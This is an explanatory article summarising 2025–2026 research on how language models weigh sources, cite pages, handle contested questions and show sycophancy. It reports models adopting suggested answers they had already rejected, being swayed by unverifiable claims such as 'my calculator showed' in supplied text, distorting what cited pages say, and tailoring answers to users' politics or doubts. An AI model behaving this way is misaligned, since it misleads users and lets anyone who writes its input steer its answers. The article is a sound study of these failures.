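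The size of an update depends heavily on how far the claim is from the first answer, and this could hide an effect of the source. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared trials that had the same question and the same distortion but different sites. The more reliable site produced the larger update in only 51 or 52 percent of these pairs. (Ties count as half, which pulls the figure towards 50.)

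The models' updates correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03). Both correlations are tiny, so the site's name had little effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a rough substitute for trustworthiness.

When a model's first answer was wrong and it changed that answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. About four in five of the claims were false by design, so this result does not estimate the harm done by real searches. Models made the best use of claims on the sets of questions they already answered well, which is more worrying for search. They were also much more accurate about members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than about other countries. Supplied material may therefore help least with subjects the model knows poorly.

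Models respond to broad differences between sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or event, first without sources and then with them. The sources were invented too, so the models had no memory of them or of the facts. They measured a source's effect by how much it changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, which fits the small effect of popularity in Learn2Discern.

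The two studies are compatible if models have learned that a civil registry is a better source than an anonymous account, but have learned little about the track records of individual news sites or make little use of what they have learned. An assistant that favours an official page may still be unable to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one.

Many of the models also chose between conflicting documents when they had no good reason to prefer one. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as an added option, and nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of less than 13 percent even when the sources were named. Someone reading an ordinary answer might not learn that the documents disagreed.

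### How a suggested answer displaces a better one

Kawada and Kellis offer a formula for what happens when a model meets a suggestion. They tested 12 open-weight models on eight kinds of problem, in more than ten million trials, and recorded how likely each model was to give various answers before it saw any suggestion. The formula is

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × exp(φ(y))

Here q(y) is the probability the model gives answer y before seeing evidence e, and p(y | e) is the probability it gives afterward. The term φ measures how strongly the evidence favors the answer it supports, and is zero for every other answer. The exponent 1 + a is the weight on the model's earlier probabilities. A rational reasoner uses a weight of 1, because new evidence is no reason to discount well-founded earlier beliefs. In the arithmetic tests, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

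Suppose a model gives the truth a probability of 0.6, its usual error 0.3 and a rare error 0.1, and that φ is 1.5. With a weight of 0.4, each probability is raised to the power 0.4, which gives 0.82, 0.62 and 0.40. If the source proposes the usual error, we multiply that error's 0.62 by e^1.5, about 4.5, to get 2.77. Dividing by the new total of 3.98 gives a probability of about 70 percent. The table shows all four cases.

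| Weight on earlier probabilities | Source proposes the usual error | Source proposes the rare error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 70% | 55% |
| 1 | 66% | 33% |

The usual error is more persuasive than the rare one at either weight, because the model was already partly inclined towards it. The low weight has a larger effect on the rare error, which a rational reasoner would probably have resisted.

The first of these effects could be very large in the experiments. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65 percent of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6 percent of the time. A source that shares a model's habitual mistakes is therefore especially likely to mislead it, and text written by a similar model could be such a source.

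The invented φ of 1.5 is small compared with the pushes Kawada and Kellis measured, which were between 7 and 36. Even a push of 7 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 1,100. That isn't always enough to make the model give the proposed answer, because many of the wrong answers started with probabilities far below one in a thousand. The formula is approximate, since some of the push spreads to answers near the proposed one.

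All nine models also gave their earlier view less weight when a number came as tool output than when a user stated it. Within a user's message, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points. The models had no way to check that anyone had used a calculator, so anyone who can write the text a model reads can claim the same authority.

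A model may adopt a suggested answer even when it has judged that answer wrong. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a solution must meet a long list of conditions, so checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. When they let the models work through the check, 11 of the 12 rejected at least 90 percent of the wrong solutions. In separate trials, they gave the models the same wrong solutions as suggestions and asked them to solve the puzzles. The models adopted between 93 and 100 percent of the solutions they had rejected, and Qwen3 32B, which had rejected every wrong solution, adopted them all.

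The models may have adopted answers they had rejected more because they answered hastily than because they had no better answer. Ministral 3B solved only 2.6 percent of the puzzles unaided, but adoption of rejected answers was also above 80 percent in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task in physics and molecular biology. In those tasks the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, yet ten of the 12 typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B often wrote more, and its adoption of wrong answers fell from 45 percent in the shortest third of its replies to 21 percent in the longest third. A model's ability to spot an error when asked is weak evidence that it will avoid the error when it answers.

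Two studies of models' internal activity suggest why an old answer can survive new evidence. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave models the current Wikipedia page of a footballer who had changed clubs, alongside a note that still named the old club. They then tracked which club the model favoured at each layer of its processing. When Qwen3 8B answered wrongly, it usually favoured the new club for some layers before switching to the old one in the final layers. The page had strengthened the new answer without weakening the old one enough. Kawada and Kellis likewise found that showing Llama 3.1 8B a wrong number strengthened that number nine times as much as it weakened the correct one. Both studies' results are for small models, and Walters and colleagues did not intervene to test what caused the errors.

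### Repetition and prestige

A weak source's claim should not become much more credible because it appears twice. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government body and two identical, conflicting tables from a single social media account. All 13 models now favoured the social media version, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When the social media claim appeared in one table headed with the names of two different accounts, the shift was about 6 points and the models still favoured the government version. Repeating the text influenced the models more than increasing the number of people behind it. In a search on California's wage, the pages that repeat one working paper's figure could therefore outweigh a single page with a better figure.

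Kawada and Kellis got a different result in arithmetic, where most models largely discounted an exact repeat of an earlier message. A different message that agreed with the first had some further effect, but less than the first. The models could work out the arithmetic themselves but had no prior information about the invented facts, so they may have relied more on the text they were given about those facts. Repetition is probably most dangerous for obscure or recent claims.

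A model can also give more weight to a source described as a specialist, even when that source offers no evidence. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After the model answered, another assistant, either anonymous or described as a specialist, disagreed without giving a reason. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0 percent of its correct answers when the critic was anonymous and 16.9 percent when the critic was described as a specialist.

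Tang and Lin worked out when revising answers raises a model's accuracy. If the fraction of first answers that are correct is a, the model must be more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. At 90 percent accuracy, it must be more than nine times as likely. None of the five models met this condition, and the specialist's disagreement lowered their accuracy by between 1.9 and 16.1 points.

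In a test where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o mini first answered 91.8 percent of the questions correctly. It then changed 70.0 percent of its wrong answers and 27.7 percent of its right ones. At those rates, out of 1,000 answers, it would correct 57 wrong ones and replace 254 right ones with wrong ones.

The critic always took the opposite side from the model, and since the models were usually right, the supposed specialist was usually wrong. A real specialist would be right much more often, so these losses do not mean that models should ignore specialists. The difference in accuracy between the two labels is the fairer test of prestige, and it ranged from a loss of 5.2 points for GPT-4o mini to a gain of 2.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

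In the most controlled version, the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label made GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. Across four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points. When the specialist gave no argument, however, GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost none.

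### Instructions that help

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four additions to their prompt. Asking the models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.09. Asking them whether their first answer was correct made them better at keeping correct answers, and asking them to think step by step improved two measures of truth discernment. Telling them to follow the rules of Bayesian updating improved source discernment but worsened truth discernment, because they then changed their answers too much.

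The reliability ratings show that the models both misjudged sources and failed to act fully on their own judgements. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores, so they were partly accurate. But the correlation between a model's own ratings and the size of its updates was only 0.46, even though the prompt told it to update more for more reliable sites.

Other attempts have produced modest gains. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to first assess how trustworthy its documents were raised its score on a test of common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19. When Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition, the effect of repeated text weakened but usually did not disappear. Further training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition on Gemma 3 4B by up to 79 percent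 and kept most of the model's preference for better sources.

Tang and Lin told models to revise an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When a critic challenged answers without giving reasons, this instruction cut the number of correct answers that three models abandoned from 171 to 76. It helped much less when the critic offered an argument, and it made no significant difference to the four newer models. An instruction like this is still worth adding to a request because it takes little effort, but it doesn't replace reading the source.

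### Links that do not support the answer

A reader can check a model's use of sources only if its links lead to pages that support what it wrote. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten search-enabled models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and assessed 761,495 citations. The title refers to links that are real and work but still mislead.

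In 30.6 percent of the citations, the answer distorted its source, most often by making a claim that the page did not contain. In 27.1 percent, the source was of an unsuitable type for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. In 5.1 percent, the page's purpose did not fit the question, for instance because the page was meant to sell something. Gemini made the same kind of mistake when it quoted a satirical radio segment as testimony.

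No model did well on both of the main tests. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0 percent of the time but distorted 42.3 percent of those it cited. Claude Haiku distorted 12.3 percent, but 30.1 percent of its citations were to unsuitable sources. Models from the same company had similar results, which suggests that the company's search system strongly influences what its models cite. However, the study covered only five companies, too few to separate the effect of search from that of other differences between them.

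An answer with several links can fail on any one of them. Depending on the model, 71 to 96 percent of answers included at least one citation that failed at least one of the three tests. This range doesn't measure how many answers were wrong, because one bad link among a dozen may not affect the main point. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support the claims attached to them.

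These percentages depend on several choices. The researchers picked forums where companies have an interest in shaping opinion, and such questions are harder to source well than most. They could download only 58 percent of the cited pages, and many of the missing ones were forums, so they regard their rates as lower bounds. But if a downloaded copy lacked a passage that the model had read, a faithful citation would look like a distortion. GPT-4o mini did the grading and agreed well with human raters on samples of 200. However, the suitability rating considers only the subject and the type of publication, so a specialist's excellent blog scores the same as a poor one.

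*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) treats invented and misattributed references as a shrinking problem, since leading systems are getting better at attribution. It argues that making models larger does not similarly improve their choice of trustworthy sources. The Learn2Discern results support this, as does Seo and colleagues' finding that larger models were little better at citing sources than smaller ones from the same company.

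### From laboratory prompts to search products

A Learn2Discern prompt contains only a claim and a site's name. A search product has usually ranked thousands of pages before the model sees any, and those pages contain dates, explanations and links. A model that ignores reliability could still give sound answers if the ranking is good, but its weakness would show if the ranking is poor. The laboratory result is best read as a measure of how much protection the model itself adds against unreliable sources.

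Ashkinaze and colleagues tested one part of this gap. They told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini either that the model had found the claim by searching the web, or that it had searched and verified that the site made the claim. Source discernment stayed near zero, so the wording of the original prompt doesn't explain the result. However, the test still didn't give the models full pages or a choice of sources.

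Walters and colleagues compared a product with a laboratory version more directly. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, about 225 facts that had changed since its training, such as which club a footballer plays for. With its normal live search, it gave the current answer to 93.5 percent of the plain questions it answered. In the laboratory version, where it chose from a fixed list of ten results, it scored 91.8 percent.

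The way it reached those answers differed much more. In live search, it answered from the short extracts on the results page, without opening any link, 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent with the fixed list. A laboratory test can therefore match a product's accuracy but fail to reproduce how it uses sources. Prompts that Luna failed in live search were generally more likely to cause failures in the laboratory too.

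Models risk giving outdated answers when they rely on search extracts without opening the page. On August 8, 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, opened no pages and said yes, citing PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Across the models in the laboratory version, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model opened a page and cited it. Putting the right page in the prompt helped a great deal. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. A person who already has the relevant document is better off pasting it in than relying on the assistant to find it.

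The cited page contradicted Luna's live answers only 2.6 percent of the time, far below the 30.6 percent that Seo and colleagues report. But Seo and colleagues also counted claims that were missing from the cited page, while Walters and colleagues counted only contradictions. Luna was also answering short questions about a single fact, usually in a fixed format. Citations are likely to be most trustworthy for such questions, and least trustworthy in long answers to messy practical questions.

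### Swapping the labels

A home test of how a model weighs sources works best with invented facts, because the model cannot have memorized them. A tester can write two short notes that give different opening dates for a museum that doesn't exist, and attribute one to the city's records office and the other to an anonymous social media account. The tester asks the model for the date, swaps the two sources and asks again in a new chat, then repeats both versions with the notes in the opposite order. If the model gives the records office's date every time, the source is affecting its answer, but if it always gives the date in the first note, the order of the notes matters more.

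The tester can paste the social media note in twice to see whether repetition changes the result. The best reply at every stage would give the records office's date and mention that the other note conflicts with it. For real answers with links, the tester can pick the two or three most important claims, ask the assistant for the exact sentence that supports each one, and search for that sentence on the linked page.

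## How a model handles contested questions

Some disputes arise because people reject a well-supported finding, others because the evidence is unsettled or because people's values differ. Each kind calls for a different answer. Research has found no link between childhood vaccines and autism, so an answer should state that plainly and mention that some people reject it. The evidence on how California's fast-food minimum wage affected jobs is unsettled, so an answer should give the rival estimates and explain why they differ. The dispute over whether abortion should be legal is about values, so an answer should set out the main positions without presenting any of them as a research finding.

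A model shows false balance when it presents a settled matter as open by treating a finding and its rejection as similarly credible. The opposite error is false certainty, which presents an open question as settled. No fixed habit avoids both errors, because a model that always offers two sides will show false balance on vaccines, and one that always gives a verdict will show false certainty about California's jobs.

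A model has to recognize whether a question is settled or contested. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, built this step into a test of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Human annotators first marked each issue as consensus or pluralism. An acceptable answer had to stick to the consensus on a consensus issue and include the main viewpoints on a pluralism issue. The annotators also counted legal and ethical agreement as consensus, which is sensible because few people want a balanced answer on whether slavery is wrong.

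When models used a detailed checklist to judge these answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each rejected more than 40 percent of the acceptable ones. Chen and colleagues examined the combinations of language and topic where these models did worst. One cause was that the models required several viewpoints on matters where people in the local culture broadly agree. The same mistake produces false balance when models write answers instead of grading them.

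### When a user doubts settled science

A user who begins with "I think this is overblown" might push a model towards false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution with three small, open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026. Cheon kept the content of each question the same and varied the user's attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Some questions were about an established fact, and others stated a myth that the model should correct.

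Across 135,000 answers, Cheon counted phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two comparable sides. None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate, strong scepticism from the user nearly tripled Llama's rate of assertive phrases, from 0.066 to 0.185, while its rates of hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. Qwen's assertive rate rose by 0.054 and its tone softened. Mistral's rose by only 0.002. Because phrase counts might reflect only style, Cheon also had an independent judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

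Mistral is the model that holds its position for the "wrong reasons". Cheon trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probes for Llama and Qwen were right every time, but the best one for Mistral was right only 72 percent of the time. Cheon concludes that Qwen detects the user's doubt and still holds its position, whereas Mistral holds its position because it barely registers the doubt. The two models behave alike, but Cheon expects only Qwen's kind of steadiness to last.

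This argument is only partly convincing. A user's attitude is not evidence about vaccines or the climate, so ignoring it is not obviously a fault in a model. Cheon also tested the models with five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, ending in conspiracy theories. Mistral began to react, but by becoming more assertive, and Qwen's position weakened the most of the three. The probes may also have detected sceptical wording without showing that a model understood it. When Cheon altered the relevant activity inside Llama to test whether it caused the behaviour, the result was not statistically significant.

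Cheon's results across fields matter more to someone relying on an answer, because they show differences that a single question about climate would not have revealed. When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly. In the five-turn conversations, its corrections of climate myths became firmer while its statements of plain climate facts became weaker, so its average score barely changed.

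### When an authority contradicts settled science

Users also cite studies and famous people. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested four models on 12 health claims. Four were clearly false, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism by halting a process of brain development. Four were overstated, such as the claim that large doses of vitamin C drastically shorten a cold. The other four were reasonable but too absolute, such as the claim that walking more than 7,500 steps a day brings no extra benefit.

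Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and then read a counter-claim that it had written itself. The researchers attributed the counter-claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user (a = 1) to the World Health Organization (a = 4). They also invented supporting evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people (e = 1) to a randomized trial of 8,200 (e = 4). Their measure, trust elasticity, is

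trust elasticity = points moved towards the counter-claim / (a × e)

The table gives the average for each kind of claim.

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Too absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Qi and Lerman call the models immune on clearly false claims because their scores there are close to zero, but Llama's score on those claims is higher than Qwen's or GPT-4o's on any kind of claim. The division also shrinks the effect of strong sources. A model that moves two points after reading about a pilot study from a Reddit user scores 2, but one that moves two points after reading about a World Health Organization trial scores only 0.125. In their appendix, Qi and Lerman report that naming the World Health Organization moved the models by one to two points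 on clearly false claims. A model that moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" still rejects the false claim, but it makes a settled matter look open.

An assistant could reasonably shift its answer somewhat if the organization really had announced such a trial. A better reply would question whether it had, because a large trial that overturned the evidence on vaccines would be major news. A user who pastes in a surprising study can ask the assistant to find the original before reconsidering its answer.

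### When the evidence is open

High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures higher than the standard theory can explain. Physicists discovered the first family, the copper-based cuprates, in 1986 and still disagree about how they work. An answer about them should report the state of the debate. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can determine this from the literature.

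The researchers collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 18,000. They used software and expert advice to list nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored how strongly each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive), using 25 expert-labelled examples as a guide. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers, with an average of 1.79 mechanisms per paper.

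The results matched the field's known history. Early papers mostly favoured electron–phonon coupling, in which atomic vibrations bind electrons into pairs. After the discovery of cuprates, support spread to several rival theories, especially antiferromagnetic fluctuations, a magnetic mechanism. Support also depended on the material, so an answer that gave one leading theory for all superconductors would leave out the most important distinction.

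Cheng and colleagues checked that the scores were stable by rerunning the scoring on 50 random papers with different wordings, settings and models. The overall pattern held, and changing the model made the largest difference. Stable scores are not necessarily correct, though, and all five models came from OpenAI, so they might share mistakes. The team judged the results against what physicists already know about the field and did not survey physicists to see whether they agreed with the scores.

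A count of papers also treats a famous experiment and a minor one alike. Cheng and colleagues therefore calculated a second score:

adjusted score = Z × score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of technique)

Z is a constant that keeps the totals comparable, and the average covers the techniques a paper uses. A technique from 2006 gets a weight of 0.37 and one from 1986 gets 0.14. For pure elements, this adjustment moved support away from electron–phonon coupling towards other mechanisms. The team suggests the shift may reveal emerging reinterpretations. But electron–phonon coupling is the textbook explanation for these materials, so the adjustment may instead have made a settled matter look open.

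Cheng and colleagues warn that how often a mechanism appears in the literature does not show whether it is correct. Their method also does not fully separate experimental findings from researchers' interpretations of them, and it counts critical citations the same as supportive ones. When an assistant reports that "most studies favour" a theory, the reader still needs to know whether the evidence rules out the alternatives.

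Scoring papers is also easier than explaining a debate. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), 12 experts wrote 67 questions about cuprates and graded answers from six systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5, without knowing which system had written them. One criterion was whether an answer gave several perspectives where the field disagrees. The two systems that answered from a curated library of 1,726 experimental papers did better on the main criteria than the four that relied on training and web search. But on a question about the evidence for one theory, even the best answers covered only a few of the ten points the experts expected.

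### When people disagree about values

No experiment can settle whether abortion should be legal, so a test of answers about it needs some other standard. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, use the approval of people on both sides. They call an answer neutral if it gets as much approval as possible from the two sides while keeping their approval equal.

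Suppose s₁ and s₂ are the average approval scores that two opposing groups give an answer. The researchers first discard any answer that another one beats with one group without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest value of

|s₁ − s₂|

Equal approval alone isn't enough, because an answer that both sides dislike equally would pass.

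The study by Stray and colleagues covered 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing where it came from. In the table, 0.5 means neither approval nor disapproval, and 0.75 means that people on average agreed with "I approve of this AI response".

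| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
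| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Grok's ordinary answers appealed to liberals and conservatives almost as evenly as the balanced answers did, but both groups liked them less. The other four models' ordinary answers generally appealed more to liberals, though on school vouchers and protection for hate speech, most models' ordinary answers appealed more to conservatives.

On average, an answer that included the opposing side's case scored only about 0.06 below one that took the reader's own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to seeing the other side at all, such as the participant who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

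That participant raises the hardest problem for this definition, deciding whose views count as a side. The researchers chose one survey question for each issue and divided people by their answers. This works for "Should abortion be legal?" but may leave out people with a third position. For future work, they suggest a rule that picks a fixed number of positions, k, to represent a population of n people. Any group with similar views and at least n/k members would be guaranteed representation. With four positions, a group would need at least a quarter of the population.

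The rule counts people without weighing their arguments, so it would guarantee a place to a false belief about vaccines if a quarter of the population held it. Stray and colleagues limited the study to questions of value for this reason. They also expect people to mark down misleading arguments, which would push answers towards the facts, but they have not tested this. Until someone does, high approval from both sides is a poor guide to whether an answer's facts are right, though it is a good sign in an answer about values.

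### How the companies test neutrality

OpenAI published its own test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), in October 2025, and Anthropic published its own, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), in November. Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was then stepping up its campaign against what it calls "woke AI".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500 on 100 topics, each topic asked from five political angles | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with opposite sides asking for the same kind of help |
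| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own opinion, covering one side more fully, refusing without good reason | Helping one side more than the other, with separate scores for leaving out opposing views and for refusing |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 models about 30 percent less biased than GPT-4o and o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

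Each company used one of its own models to grade its models, so their results call for caution. Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

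The comparison between companies was also uneven because Anthropic ran Claude with its standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Such instructions can make a difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which users saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many of them more neutral.

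The approval study, which used mostly newer models, partly checks Anthropic's ranking. GPT and Llama, which scored lowest in Anthropic's ranking, also had the widest gaps between liberal and conservative approval, and Grok had the narrowest. Because the two methods are very different, this agreement gives the ranking some support.

Neither company's test measures whether an answer accurately reflects the overall evidence. Anthropic looks for similar "strength of evidence" in the answers to both sides, which is fair when each side has a comparable case. If one prompt asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other for evidence that they do not, two equally strong answers would be false balance. OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage avoids this problem in principle, because it applies only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", but the grader still has to decide which questions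 meet that condition.

### The federal standard

The United States government requires the language models it buys to be truthful and neutral. President Trump ordered this in July 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

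These principles fit the three kinds of question fairly well. Truth-seeking requires a plain answer on settled matters and an admission of doubt on open ones, and neutrality covers disputes about values. But Vought gives no method for deciding which kind a question is, and people often disagree about that. For example, a firm answer on climate change will seem partisan to someone who thinks the science is open, and a hesitant one will seem untruthful to someone who thinks it is settled.

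The memo sets no pass mark either. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's tests, and for a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests that use pairs of prompts, as Anthropic's test does. If a seller refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

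Agencies were still working out the details in late 2026. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. The agency's new contract language took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon sent its buyers its own guidance on the two principles that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Readers can infer little about the reliability of any particular answer from a seller's compliance with these rules.

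### Is neutrality a position of its own?

Every neutral answer depends on choices that are not neutral, such as which sides to include, what to call them and how much space to give each. Stray and colleagues accept this and think a model can avoid taking a view only by refusing to answer. They also reject the idea that a neutral model would never change anyone's mind, because a model that never did would have to withhold the facts most likely to persuade people.

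The researchers defend neutrality as a way for a model to keep the trust of people on both sides, as mediators do. A model that both sides trust gives them a shared source of information. Because neutrality is chosen for this purpose, someone with another purpose can reasonably reject it. The researchers agree that there are good arguments for models that campaign openly for a cause, and want only some widely used models to be neutral.

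A sharper criticism, from legal scholarship on equality, is that treating two sides alike may preserve the imbalance between them if one has far more power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people dispute which side is more powerful. The first reply works only for groups that count as a side, and a small minority might not under the n/k rule.

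A balanced answer reflects someone's choice of which positions to include, so it is worth asking the assistant which ones it left out.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy causes a different kind of error, because the answer depends on who is asking. A model that can correctly identify a question as settled may still describe it as open to a user who doubts the answer. It may also describe a policy as a clear success to a supporter and a clear failure to an opponent, which gives both false certainty.

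In the approval study, people on average rated answers on their own side about 0.75 and answers on the other side less than 0.5. Developers who train a model on users' ratings without correcting for this would reward it for guessing a user's politics and agreeing. Balanced answers rated only about 0.06 lower than agreeing ones, which suggests that developers could train a model towards balance without making it much less popular.

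OpenAI's category of amplifying the user's view directly measures this behaviour. In its October 2025 results, amplification was one of the three most common forms of bias, along with personal opinions and one-sided coverage. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal prompts having the strongest effect. It estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The great majority of ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is not the rate for angry political questions.

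In Cheon's 2026 results, Llama became more insistent about the climate when the user was sceptical, which is the opposite of sycophancy, but it made some concessions on vaccine myths. In both cases the user's attitude changed an answer that should have depended on the evidence. A model may change its tone for a worried or doubtful person, or spend longer on the point they question, but it should give the same account of what is known.

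### What three answers should say about their own standing

A sentence or two in an answer can show the reader what kind of question is being answered. The table gives an example for each kind.

| Question | What the answer should say about its standing | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?" | "No. Large studies have looked for a link and found none. Some people still believe in one, but researchers do not regard this as an open question." | "Experts say no, but many parents disagree, so it's up to you to decide." |
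| "How do cuprate superconductors work?" | "Physicists have not agreed on an explanation. Magnetic fluctuations have a lot of support, but other theories remain in contention and no experiment has settled the matter." | "Cuprates superconduct because of magnetic fluctuations." |
| "Should other states copy California's $20 fast-food wage?" | "That depends partly on evidence that is still disputed and partly on what you value. Estimates of the effect on jobs range from roughly none to a loss of about 3.5 percent. People also differ over how to weigh higher pay for most workers against fewer jobs for some." | "Yes, because it raised pay," or "No, because it cost jobs." |

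The wage question mixes evidence with values, so calling the whole subject "controversial" would be as unhelpful as giving a flat verdict.

A reader can test an assistant by asking each question three times in new chats, once neutrally and once as a convinced supporter of each side. If the assistant makes the same mistake every time about whether the question is settled or contested, it has probably misclassified the question. If its judgment changes with the asker's apparent beliefs, sycophancy is the more likely cause, and asking neutrally should help. Given Cheon's results, it is also worth continuing each chat for several turns, since an assistant that states a fact firmly at first may weaken it by the fifth objection.

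## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

An answer about California's fast-food wage should sound more certain about the pay rate than about the job losses. The difference helps a reader only if the claims a model states firmly are right more often than the ones it hedges. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares it to weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

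### Measuring the gap

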